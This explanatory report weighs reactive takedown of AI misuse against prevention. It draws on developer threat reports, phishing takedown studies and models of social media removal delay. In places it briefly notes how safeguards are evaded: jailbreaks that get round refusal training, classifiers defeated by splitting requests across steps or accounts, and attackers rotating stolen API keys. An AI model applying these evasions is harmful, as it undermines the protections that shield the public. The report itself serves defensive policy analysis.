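# Can fast detection and takedown substitute for prevention in AI misuse?

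## Reacting to AI misuse and preventing it: what each involves

AI misuse occurs when a person uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system to cause harm or break the law. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines it as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". The term excludes accidents and harm that a system causes on its own. People misuse AI models for fraud, hacking, propaganda and sexual deepfakes (fabricated images of real people), and some may try to use them for work on dangerous pathogens. The company that develops a model can defend against misuse in two ways. Prevention means stopping the model from giving harmful help at all. Reactive defence means letting the model answer, watching for abuse, and then removing the output, the user or the weakness that allowed the misuse. The question is whether fast enough reaction can make prevention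 unnecessary.

A hypothetical scammer courts lonely people on dating sites and wants a chatbot to write the letters. Under prevention, the scammer asks for a message that will get a widower to send money, and the chatbot refuses, or a second program blocks the answer before it appears. The scammer then asks for a warm letter from an engineer working abroad, without mentioning money. The chatbot writes it, because a novelist might ask for the same thing. Under reactive defence, the chatbot writes both letters. After nine days, a monitoring program flags the account for courting forty people under six names. An investigator reads the logs, and a day later the developer closes the account and alerts the dating site, which deletes the profiles. By then two victims have sent money, and the scammer still has the letters. The exposure time, which is the delay in detecting the misuse plus the delay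 in acting on it, is ten days.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. OpenAI divides such scams into the "ping" (first contact), the "zing" (strong emotion) and the "sting" (taking the money). The scammers used OpenAI's ChatGPT to write advertisements, ran an automated chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, and had "mentors" press victims for ever larger payments. OpenAI banned the accounts. Judging by their own messages, the scammers had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify either figure. The scammers also asked ChatGPT for translations, bookkeeping and help with a website, and a filter that checks each request separately would have little basis for blocking those.

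The main argument for reacting is that help of this kind is dual use, and the request alone does not show whether the user's purpose is legitimate or harmful. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a question about the best ways to hack a certain network, which a criminal and a security professional would word the same way. Someone who intervenes later knows more, including what the person did with the answer, and so disturbs fewer innocent users. The police mostly work this way, finding and punishing crimes more than preventing them.

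In *Deployment corrections* (2023), a plan for handling incidents with AI models, O'Brien, Ee and Williams point out that modern engineering practice puts designing out hazards ahead of responding to accidents. They offer reaction as a fallback for when checks before release fall short. Anderljung and Hazell also favour restricting what a model can do when later measures are too weak, the potential harm is high and the restriction can be narrowly targeted.

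### How a developer sees its users and cuts them off

Both defences depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and users reach it over the internet. Most people open an account and type into a website or an app. Programmers use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests. Each request includes an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer to bill. Other users go through a company that buys access and resells it. Many of these companies are legitimate, but a reseller network sells access through false, stolen or shared accounts.

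With any of these routes, requests go through the developer's machines, so the developer can log and screen the traffic, link it to an account and stop answering. But anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model without the developer's involvement. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their plan because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". Prevention is also weaker for these models. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

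Even when a developer hosts its model and can see each request, it may not know who sent it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the developer of the Claude models, describes a criminal trade in API keys. Thieves can resell a stolen key or run their own work at the owner's expense. The key also hides their identity, because the log shows the legitimate customer's name. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist who was attacking European political parties and media scanned public software packages for exposed keys, then rotated among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Cancelling a key in such a case also cuts off the customer who owns it, while the thief switches to another.

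### The measures on each side

Prevention can start before anyone uses the model. The developer can withhold a capability, for instance by filtering texts about weapons out of the training data. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an inventory of methods from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, gives two reasons why this works only in part: much of the same knowledge serves vaccine research or network defence, and a user can paste the missing information into the conversation. The developer can also withhold the whole model. In September 2026 Google kept Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI decided that month not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Both companies cited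 safety, which includes more than misuse.

In refusal training, the developer trains a model on examples of declining harmful requests. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place, so a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get round the training) can still draw that knowledge out. Developers who train harder against jailbreaks risk making the model refuse ordinary medical questions. A safeguard classifier is a separate program that screens the model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Users can sometimes defeat it by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking steps, or by spreading the steps over several accounts.

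On the reactive side everything starts with monitoring. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the laboratory Google DeepMind, gives its goal as spotting attempts to reach dangerous capabilities and responding so that the person cannot use any access to cause severe harm. By that standard a monitor can succeed after the model has already answered, as long as the severe harm never comes. Monitoring has its own costs, among them false alarms over innocent requests. Once a developer has found misuse, it has several things it can do:

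- It can warn, suspend or ban the user. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That total includes breaches of its commercial terms and its rules on supported countries, so it is no count of misuse in the sense used here. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans and won about 42,000 of the appeals, roughly one in ten.
- It can remove outputs, but only from its own servers. Once a user has copied a text or an image elsewhere, the removal is up to whoever hosts the copy.
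- It can repair the safeguard that failed, for instance by adding the new jailbreak to the training data of the model and the classifiers. Developers call this rapid response when they do it quickly and from a few examples.
- It can limit the service. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its cap on requests per hour, learns that automated agents built on its model are running a destabilisation campaign against a small country, and brings the cap back for everyone except customers such as emergency services.
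- It can withdraw the model.

Withdrawing a model is rare, and it affects every user at once. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for everyone, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The models had been out for three days. The order arose from a disputed jailbreak, and Anthropic called it disproportionate, according to Stan (2026) in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 took two weeks to return worldwide, Fortune (2026) reported.

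Identity checks and trusted access fall between prevention and reaction. An identity check discourages some offenders beforehand and makes it harder for a banned one to open a new account, but it doesn't block any requests. Trusted access gives a sensitive capability only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, includes a version that combines prevention and reaction, in which the developer starts with vetted users and gradually widens access depending on the results of monitoring.

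Prevention and reaction overlap in other ways too. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating advanced AI, counts the review of usage logs as monitoring and input filters as prevention, but one classifier can both block a request and log it for an investigator. Reaction also informs prevention. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the company's routine as detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share, where "strengthen" means using the findings to improve classifiers and other safeguards. A developer that gave up prevention entirely would therefore lose part of its ability to react, since it would have no safeguards to improve.

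### What a takedown removes, and how it comes back

Takedown usually means removing content, an account, a website or a service after a notice or a detection. With AI, defenders can also remove the weakness in the safeguards. The choice of target matters a good deal because each can return in a different way.

Deleted content can be uploaded again, as when someone reposts a scammer's photographs and letters to the dating site that removed them or to another site. Hash matching helps by comparing short digital fingerprints to recognise copies of known material. It produced 12,614 of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic filed in the first half of 2026. Material that nobody has fingerprinted yet has to be detected another way.

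A banned person comes back under a new name, with a new account or a stolen key, and a closed service reopens at another address. The offender may also move to a different company's model, which specialists call displacement. When a developer trains a model to resist one jailbreak, attackers look for a variation that the training did not cover. The Frontier Model Forum calls this pattern a "cat-and-mouse dynamic".

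The return gap is the time between a removal and the reappearance of the same material, person or service. If the gap is shorter than the time needed to detect the return, even prompt takedown achieves little. Takedown also leaves related material in place. Banning a scammer doesn't remove the letters already in victims' inboxes, and the scammer can still post the prompts that produced them for others to use.

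### Notice and takedown in copyright law

The best-known system built on reaction comes from copyright. Section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects websites that store users' uploads from having to pay damages for what those users did, provided the websites meet certain conditions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes the process. A copyright owner who finds an illegal copy sends the host a notice identifying the work and the copy's location. The host must then remove the copy "expeditiously" and tell the user who posted it. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, and the host must then restore the material after ten to fourteen business days unless the owner goes to court. The law doesn't define "expeditiously" in hours, and the Copyright Office expects large hosts to act faster than small ones. The host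 must also close the accounts of repeat infringers, but it doesn't have to check uploads before they appear.

Copyright takedown provides more than 25 years of large-scale experience with reacting instead of preventing. As with AI misuse, somebody has to find the bad item, somebody has to act, some removals are wrong, and much of the material comes back. The Copyright Office gives two explanations for why a removed work might be on the site again. One is that the owner is looking at a different copy, which the first notice did not cover.

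The analogy with copyright may fail because removing the material does not always stop the harm. An illegally copied song harms its owner while the copy is online, and taking it down ends the loss from that copy. A model's answer may be only one step towards a larger harm, and deleting it does not make the reader forget it. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who in 2021 reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program so that it looked for poisons. Within hours, on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules. A takedown notice for that list would be useless once somebody had saved it.

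But the same fact can also help the defender. Someone with a list of poisons still has to obtain ingredients and make the substance, and a chemical supplier that screens its orders can stop the attempt at that point. So when the harm requires further steps after the answer, there is still time to intervene, provided someone is watching those steps. Cases also differ in who can detect the misuse. Copyright owners know their own works and have a reason to search for copies, whereas the scammer's victims never see the conversation with the chatbot, so the developer has to find it without their help.

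### When reaction counts as a substitute

Reaction substitutes for prevention if it meets two conditions. It must, on its own, keep harm to a level society accepts, even if prevention would stop more. It must also burden developers and users no more than prevention would. These burdens include the developer's spending, the refusal of legitimate requests under prevention, and wrongful bans and the loss of privacy from logging under reaction.

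Society has not settled how much risk is acceptable, but there are procedures for deciding it. Developers who sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* must define measurable levels of risk, leave a safety margin, and restrict or recall a model whose risk is not acceptable. The developers themselves propose the limit of acceptable risk. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) define the limit as a threshold on expected large-scale harm, counting only the risk that the AI system adds to what people could already do without it. Their hypothetical developer needs up to a month to notice and correct a rising risk, a figure they call arbitrary. It must therefore show that risk will stay under the threshold for the coming month even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. A developer that reacts more slowly must show this for a longer period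 and keep current risk further below the threshold.

For the cost side Anderljung and Hazell offer a formula, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It compares the harm that a measure averts with the legitimate value that it destroys:

$$\frac{\text{misuses}}{\text{uses}} \times \frac{\text{harm per misuse}}{\text{value per use}} \times \frac{\text{share of misuses caught}}{\text{share of uses caught by mistake}} \times \frac{\text{effect on a caught misuse}}{\text{effect on a caught use}}$$

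A result above 1 means the measure does more good than harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request for a love letter in a thousand comes from a scammer and that such a request does 200 times as much harm as an honest one does good. The first two fractions then multiply to about 0.2. A filter that blocks 60 percent of the scammers' requests and 5 percent of the honest ones scores 0.2 × 12, or 2.4. Suppose also that bans reach half the scammers, each after half the harm is done, and hit one honest user in a thousand. The bans score 0.2 × 500 × 0.5, or 50.

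By this measure, the bans are about twenty times better value, but they leave 75 percent of the harm in place, compared with 40 percent for the filter. Whether they can replace the filter depends on whether that much remaining harm is tolerable, which may differ between love letters and poisons.

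## How much harm is done before removal

The value of a removal depends on when the harm happens. If a scam takes most of its money on the first afternoon, a ban on the third day saves little, whereas the same ban would stop nearly all of a fraud that would otherwise run for months. To put numbers on this, let $h(t)$ be the rate at which an item or an operation does harm at time $t$ after it starts, for example in dollars stolen per day. Removal after an exposure time $D$ leaves the earlier harm in place and avoids the rest:

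$$\text{share of harm avoided} = \frac{\int_D^\infty h(t)\,dt}{\int_0^\infty h(t)\,dt}$$

The simplest assumption is exponential decay, in which the rate of harm falls by half at regular intervals. The half-life of harm, $H$, is the time an item takes to do half of the harm it would ever do, and the formula becomes:

$$\text{share of harm avoided} = 2^{-D/H}$$

| Half-life of harm | Removal after 1 hour | Removal after 24 hours | Removal after 48 hours |
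|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| 24 hours | 97% | 50% | 25% |
| 30 days | 99.9% | 98% | 95% |

Faster removal helps most when the delay and the half-life are similar. Cutting the delay from 48 hours to one hour raises the share of harm prevented by 72 percentage points if the half-life is a day, but by fewer than five if it is a month. Only the ratio of the delay $D$ to the half-life $H$ matters, so making harmful posts spread half as fast helps as much as halving the delay.

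### How quickly posts reach their audience

In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) tracked the view counts of about 5,000 posts on Twitter (now X). The median post received half of its first day's views within about 80 minutes. If views declined exponentially with that half-life, removing a post after 24 hours would prevent only about four views in a million. That estimate is much too low, because about a third of the posts with any views on the first day saw their view counts grow by more than another 10 percent over the next two days.

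Facebook posts show the same long tail. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, followed 2.6 million posts from news and entertainment pages and counted engagement (likes, shares and comments). The median post took three hours to get half of its engagement, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025), but 16.5 percent of engagement came after the first 48 hours. If engagement had decayed exponentially with a three-hour half-life, about 0.0015 percent would have come after 48 hours.

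Edelson and colleagues also estimate that the removals prevented 24 to 30 percent of the engagement the posts would have received if they had stayed up. An earlier Facebook study, *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023), found a similar figure for US news pages around the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. In the weeks before the attack, posts that disappeared had been up for a median of 21 hours, and their removal prevented 21 percent of their predicted engagement. Facebook began removing older posts about a week after the attack. Those it removed more than 30 hours after publication had already received more than 99 percent of their predicted engagement.

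Both studies measure engagement, which is only a proxy for harm, and neither team could tell why a particular post had disappeared. Edelson thinks most of the removed posts in the later study were spam.

### When each post triggers others

The exponential formula treats every post as separate. In practice a harmful post may provoke replies and imitations that are harmful too, and removing it early also prevents some of those. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, model this with a self-exciting process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate of new posts at time $t$ is

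$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \phi(t - t_i)$$

The constant $\mu$ covers posts that people write spontaneously. Each earlier post, published at time $t_i$, adds an amount $\phi$, which is larger for authors with more followers and fades as the post ages. Schneider and Rizoiu model this fading as a power law, proportional to $(\tau + c)^{-(1+\theta)}$, where $\tau$ is the post's age, $c$ is a reaction time of 30 seconds and $\theta$ sets how quickly people forget. Under this law, $\phi$ falls steeply at first and then very slowly.

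In this model, the potential harm of a post, $n^*$, is the average number of further harmful posts it triggers directly if nobody removes it. It resembles the basic reproduction number of a disease, the average number of people one patient infects. With a potential harm of 0.75, one post leads on average to 0.75 direct follow-ups, which lead to $0.75^2$ more, and so on. The total, including the original, is $1/(1 - 0.75)$, or four posts. The half-life is the time a post takes to trigger half of its direct follow-ups.

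Now suppose that the platform removes every harmful post when it reaches age $D$. Each post then has time to trigger only $n^*_D$ others, and the total shrinks to $1/(1 - n^*_D)$. The harm reduction is the proportion by which the total has fallen:

$$\text{harm reduction} = 1 - \frac{1 - n^*}{1 - n^*_D} = \frac{n^* - n^*_D}{1 - n^*_D}$$

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to Twitter posts from the second half of 2022, 479,051 of them with the hashtag #climatescam and 278,899 with #americafirst or #americansfirst. For #climatescam, the median potential harm was 0.75 and the median half-life was 7.5 minutes, which means that removal after 24 hours reduces harm by 29 percent. The nationalist hashtags had a longer half-life of 14 minutes but a lower potential harm of 0.44, and the reduction was 13 percent. For the most viral discussions, the reduction exceeded 50 percent. In an article for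 general readers, they summarise the result as a reduction of "up to 50%".

With a half-life of 7.5 minutes, the exponential formula would give almost no saving from removal after a day. The long tail accounts for part of the difference. Under exponential decay every halving takes the same time, but in the fitted power law each takes about sixteen times as long as the one before. A typical #climatescam post triggers half of its direct follow-ups within 7.5 minutes, three quarters within about two hours, and seven eighths within about 34 hours. About 14 percent are still to come if the platform removes the post after a day.

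Preventing a follow-up also prevents the follow-ups it would have had, which roughly doubles that reduction. Removal after a day cuts the average number of direct follow-ups per post from 0.75 to 0.65, and the total from 4 posts to 2.8. For the same reason, late removal works better against more viral material. With the same tail and a potential harm of 0.9 direct follow-ups per post, the total would fall from 10 posts to 4.5.

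The result depends heavily on the assumption that the platform finds every harmful follow-up and removes each one at the same age. If it removed only the original post, the reduction in the #climatescam example would drop from 29 percent to about 10 percent. The model also measures removal time from when a post appears, whereas platforms usually measure it from when somebody reports the post. Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to all posts with a given hashtag, harmful or not, on the assumption that both kinds spread alike. The model leaves out wrongful removals, copies on other platforms and people who post the same thing again, and it counts posts but doesn't measure their effects on readers.

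*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger benefit from removal after about a day than Schneider and Rizoiu do. It simulates illegal posts spreading through the feeds of about 10,000 accounts, in a network built from Twitter follower data. Removing posts after an average of one day cut views and the number of people reached by about 60 percent. With delays below nine hours the reduction was 95 percent or more, and beyond 46 days removal made no noticeable difference. One reason for the larger benefit is that the simulated platform deletes a post and all its reshares at once, while Schneider and Rizoiu give each follow-up its own 24 hours. Another is that the one-day delay is an average over random removal times, so half of the posts are gone within 17 hours. A platform that can recognise copies by hash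 matching is closer to this simulation than one that has to find each harmful reply separately.

Schneider and Rizoiu chose 24 hours because they mistakenly believed that the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, sets that limit. In the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), a host that learns of illegal content must act "expeditiously" to keep its protection from liability, decide on notices in a "timely" manner, and handle those from officially recognised "trusted flaggers" without undue delay. The 24-hour figure appears only in the preamble, which cites a voluntary 2016 code on hate speech as an example. Under a revised code, which the European Commission (2025) welcomed, platforms should make their best efforts to review two thirds of certain hate-speech notices within 24 hours. The mistake doesn't affect the model, which accepts any delay, but its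 results for 24 hours don't describe what the law guarantees.

### Phishing, where most of the emails go out early

In phishing, criminals send emails that lure people to a fake website, usually imitating a bank's, and steal the passwords entered there. Banks and specialist companies defend against this largely by finding the sites and having them taken down. *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites* (Moore, Clayton and Stern, 2009) compared phishing sites from one week in September 2008 with an archive of spam to see when the emails for each site went out.

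Ordinary phishing sites sat on hacked or free web servers. A smaller group, called fast-flux sites, hid behind a constantly changing set of infected computers. Criminals sent 53 percent of the spam for ordinary sites on the first day of the campaign, and 85 percent for fast-flux sites. Detection often came too late to affect most of this spam. For ordinary sites, 16 percent of the spam went out more than a day before the site was detected and 3 percent more than a day after. The rest went out within a day of detection, before or after.

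Criminals had already sent 96 percent of their spam for an ordinary site, and more than 99.99 percent for a fast-flux one, by the time it came down. These figures may understate the benefit of takedown, since the spammers may have stopped because the site was gone, and the data do not include the emails they would otherwise have sent. Moore and colleagues therefore looked at sites still running a week after detection, and found that criminals went on to send new spam for 35 percent of the ordinary sites and 75 percent of the fast-flux ones. The researchers conclude that takedown does help, though their data cannot show how many emails it prevented. Their spam archive also covered only about a tenth of the ordinary sites, probably those with the larger campaigns.

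Later research measured when victims visited phishing pages, rather than when criminals sent spam. For *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020), Oest, Zhang and colleagues worked with a large financial company. Many phishing pages loaded images directly from the company's servers, so its logs recorded each victim's visit to those pages. Over a year, the researchers counted 4.8 million victims. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last, and defenders detected it after nine hours. Browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect.

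About 38 percent of the visits came after detection, so defenders could have prevented at most that share even if they had all acted the moment an attack was detected. Only earlier detection could have prevented the other 62 percent. A few attacks were far more successful than average. The largest tenth accounted for 89 percent of victims, and some stayed online for as long as nine months. Even a slow takedown of those attacks would have prevented a good deal of harm.

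### When the offender comes back

So far the calculation has ended with the removal. Many offenders return, and the harm then starts again. If an offender is active for an exposure time $E$ before each removal and away for a return gap $G$ after it, then over a long period

$$\text{share of time active} = \frac{E}{E + G}$$

The scammer on the dating sites had an exposure time of ten days. If the scammer opens a new account three days after each ban, and the developer takes ten days to find each one, the scammer is still active 77 percent of the time.

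| Exposure time | Return gap | Share of time active | Removals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 3 days | 77% | 28 |
| 10 days | 60 days | 14% | 5 |
| 1 day | 3 days | 25% | 91 |
| 10 days | 30 days | 25% | 9 |

The developer can bring the scammer's active time below 77 percent by keeping the scammer out for longer, perhaps with identity checks, or by finding each new account sooner. Faster detection and longer exclusion can substitute for each other here because that percentage depends only on the ratio of $E$ to $G$. Cutting the exposure time from ten days to one lowers it to 25 percent, and so does lengthening the gap from three days to thirty. To reach 14 percent through faster detection alone, against someone who returns after three days, the developer would have to ban each new account within twelve hours.

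The exchange is less even than it looks because relying on speed means catching the same person 91 times a year instead of nine, with another chance each time to miss the new account or ban an innocent user. The formula also counts the gap as time without harm, which is wrong if the scammer spends it using another company's model.

It also assumes that harm accrues evenly while the offender is active. Suppose instead that each return starts a new campaign that does half of its remaining harm every six hours, as a phishing campaign might. After one day the campaign has done 94 percent of its harm, so removing it then prevents little. An offender who is caught after one day and returns three days later runs 91 nearly complete campaigns a year, while one who is caught after ten days and returns thirty days later runs nine. Both are active for a quarter of the time, but the first does more than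 nine times as much harm. For fast campaigns, keeping the offender out therefore prevents far more harm than faster removal does, unless the developer can act within hours.

### Three harm profiles

What a delay costs therefore depends on the shape of $h(t)$, and for AI misuse three shapes cover most of the ground.

Harmful content that spreads, such as a propaganda post or a sexual deepfake, does much of its damage within hours, as people see it and pass it on, and then continues at a lower rate for days or longer. Even a short delay therefore adds harm, though late removal can still be worthwhile if it reaches the copies. Because a few items do most of the damage, moderators need to prioritize well as well as work quickly. Goldstein and colleagues studied posts from the weeks before the Capitol attack and found that, of the 3,843 that disappeared, 61 viral ones had drawn 45 percent of the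 engagement and had typically stayed up longer than the rest. Schneider and Rizoiu suggest estimating potential harm from earlier discussions of the same topic and sending human reviewers to the most viral material first. Truong and colleagues propose that platforms show a doubtful post to fewer people while they decide, so that any harm builds more slowly and they don't have to remove the post hastily.

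Other harm accumulates steadily. The fake dating agency that OpenAI described apparently took in thousands of dollars a day for as long as it ran. Each day of delay does about as much harm as the one before, so a ban in the third week is still worthwhile if the operation would otherwise have run for a year. The share of time the agency is active is therefore a fair measure of the harm, and each extra day between a ban and the agency's return spares victims about a day's losses.

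The harm can also come in a single event, such as a break-in at a hospital's computer system or the release of a poison. Removal may then prevent all of the harm, but only if it happens before the event, and late removal is worst where the harm cannot be undone. If an attacker needs five days to prepare, a developer that cuts the time it takes to remove them from ten days to six is still too late, while a further cut to four could prevent the whole attack. Where attackers differ, the share of attacks prevented is at most the share that take longer to prepare than the developer takes to remove the attacker. This limit assumes that the attacker needs the model until the end. Someone who has all the useful answers by the second day can carry on without an account, so the developer has to remove them before they get the last useful answer, unless somebody else can stop the later steps.

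## What makes removal fast or slow

Researchers have timed removal most carefully for phishing sites. A bank that finds one, or a specialist company it has hired, asks whoever runs the server to delete the site, and courts and police rarely take part.

### How long a phishing site stays online

Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, took their list of sites from PhishTank, where volunteers report suspicious links. For eight weeks their software visited every site twice an hour and compared the page with the previous copy. Phishing pages almost never change, so any change meant somebody had removed the site. The 1,695 ordinary sites lasted a median of 20 hours after the report, but the average was 62 hours, and one site lasted over seventeen weeks.

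These lifetimes fit a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Moore and Clayton explain that this shape arises when several independent conditions must all hold before something happens. A site comes down only if someone detects it and the host knows how to deal with phishing, and it helps if the bank has contacts in the right country. With lifetimes in hours, the fitted parameters are $\mu = 3.01$ and $\sigma = 1.47$, which give

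$$\text{median} = e^{\mu} \approx 20 \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2} \approx 60$$

On the same curve, sites that last more than a week make up about 7 percent of the total but account for half of all the hours that phishing sites spend online. If defenders could instantly remove the half of sites that already come down fastest, they would cut those hours by only about 7 percent. Removing every site within a week would cut them by 30 percent.

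The longer a phishing page stays online, the more people fall for it. Some hacked servers published their visitor statistics, and a few phishers left the stolen details where anyone could read them. After excluding obvious fakes, which made up about half the entries, Moore and Clayton estimate that a site has about 18 victims if it is removed within a day of being reported, and eight more for each further day. The average site has about 30 victims, so a bank that got every site removed on the first day would spare only 12 of them per site. The daily figures are rough because they come from only twenty sites.

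This study also starts timing late, when a report is made. In their 2009 comparison of spam and phishing sites, Moore and colleagues counted from the first spam email instead, and the mean lifetime of ordinary sites rose from 52 hours to 134 hours.

Moore and Clayton conclude that even slow removal reduces the damage, but removal isn't fast enough to be the only defence. They have more hope for bank controls that stop a thief from moving money out with a stolen password.

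### How one gang kept its sites up

About half of the PhishTank reports in those eight weeks concerned a single gang, known as rock-phish. An ordinary phisher puts the fake page on one server, and the site is gone once the host deletes that page. The rock-phish gang instead bought meaningless domain names such as lof80.info and pointed them at a pool of hacked machines, which relayed each visitor to a hidden server holding up to twenty fake bank websites. When a host cleaned one machine, the gang pointed the name at another.

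To end the attack, a bank had to persuade the registrar, the company that had sold the domain name, to suspend the name. The address didn't contain any bank's name, and the fake page wasn't on the registrar's machines. The gang's domains lasted 95 hours on average, with a median of 55. After the gang moved to fast-flux hosting, the average rose to 196 hours.

Part of the gang's advantage was novelty. Its Hong Kong domain names lasted much longer in the first month of use than they did later, after the registrar had learned how to respond. Similarly, when phishers discovered the Italian free host alice.it in April 2007, the company removed nothing until early May, then became much quicker. Attackers gain by moving to a company that has not seen the trick before.

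### Phishing lifetimes today

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, checked 286,237 phishing links every half hour over five months. The median lifetime after a link was reported was 5.5 hours, about a quarter of the 2007 figure. The mean was 54 hours, almost the same as in 2007, because a minority of links stayed up much longer. The comparison with 2007 is rough because the newer study used a different source of reports, counted links instead of sites, and included pages that the phishers themselves had probably taken down.

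Browser warnings added little protection. Google Safe Browsing, the list behind the warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, flagged 18 percent of the links, and 84 percent of those were already dead when they were flagged.

Lee and colleagues also found that sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median lifetime of 17 days, compared with two hours for sites that changed once. They take this as a sign that changing a page helps it evade detection. That may be true, but a crawler that checks every half hour needs at least two days to record 100 changes, so only sites that lasted that long could be in the group.

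Other recent figures range from an hour to more than a week, partly because researchers define removal differently. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that phishing domains lost their registration an average of 11.5 days after detection, though the pages themselves may have gone offline long before. In an experiment for *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of maliciously registered domains, researchers reported 768 phishing domains to registrars. Those domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for domains the researchers didn't report. Reporting did not speed up removal, perhaps because the registrars already subscribed to lists of abusive domains.

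### Who asks, and how badly they want it

A second study, *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008), compared removal times across several kinds of illegal site, not just phishing. These included fake escrow agents, which pretend to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive, and mule-recruitment sites, which hire people to pass on stolen funds.

| Type of site | Who pressed for removal | Mean lifetime (hours) | Median lifetime (hours) |
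|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free web hosts, known to the impersonated company | The company | 4 | 0 |
| Phishing on free web hosts, unknown to the company | Nobody with a duty to act | 115 | 29 |
| Phishing on fast-flux networks | Banks | 96 | 26 |
| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 222 | 25 |
| Mule recruitment | Volunteers, as a low priority | 308 | 188 |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 719 | 288 |
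| Online pharmacies on fast-flux networks | Apparently nobody | 1,371 | 1,405 |

A median of zero means that most of the sites had gone before the researchers' first visit.

Legal penalties explain little of this pattern. Phishing sites came down fastest, even though in 2008 no law anywhere specified what a phishing notice had to contain or punished a host for ignoring one. Child sexual abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, yet they stayed up for a month on average. Evasion explains only part of the pattern. Pharmacy and phishing sites used the same fast-flux technique, but the pharmacy sites lasted fourteen times as long.

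Moore and Clayton conclude that the incentives of whoever requests removal affect its speed more than any other factor. A bank loses money and its customers' trust while a fake page is up, so it keeps asking until the page is gone. Sites that recruit money mules also harm banks, but they harm the banks collectively. A bank that worked to remove them might mainly help a competitor, so the banks left the work to volunteers.

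One pair of cases comes close to an experiment on whether sites come down faster when they impersonate a real company. In October 2007 a gang recruiting money mules impersonated a real firm, the Draper Investment Company, on seven domains. Someone, presumably the firm, had all seven removed at the same time, after an average of 40 hours. Eight days later the gang returned with the same design under an invented name, Cronos Investment. With no real company to object, those sites lasted 214 hours.

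The rest of the evidence is weaker, because the types of site differ in more than who wants them removed. The child-abuse figures in particular are hard to explain by motive alone, since persistence works only when whoever wants the material removed is free to contact the host. Britain's hotline, the Internet Watch Foundation, cares a great deal about removal and expects British hosts to act within two days. But it reported material hosted abroad only to the authorities of the country concerned, because contacting foreign hosts directly would be "treading on other people's toes". Police forces then had to pass the report to the right local office, and some preferred to collect evidence first.

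The requester also has to know the site exists. Phishing pages on free web hosts lasted 4 hours if the impersonated company knew of them and 115 hours if it did not, although it had the same motive to remove them in both cases. That difference is larger than the one between phishing sites and pharmacy sites.

### Companies that kept their lists to themselves

Moore and Clayton traced many of these blind spots to the removal companies that banks hire. Each company collected its own list of phishing sites and did not share it with the others. If only a competitor knew about a fake page, the company the bank had hired did nothing. Moore told Harvard Magazine that the companies under contract did not know about more than a third of the pages impersonating the banks.

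The researchers received lists from both sides, so they could measure the effect. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a summary on their research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that a site lasted about five days longer if the responsible company never learned of it, and two days longer if it learned late. The researchers estimated that this put an extra $326 million a year at risk. In *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"*, Clayton (2008) gives figures for two companies over six months. Sharing lists would have cut the total time that sites attacking the first company's clients stayed online from about a million hours to 418,000, but for the second company only from 78,000 to 61,000. The second company seems to have had a better list, so it had less to gain from sharing.

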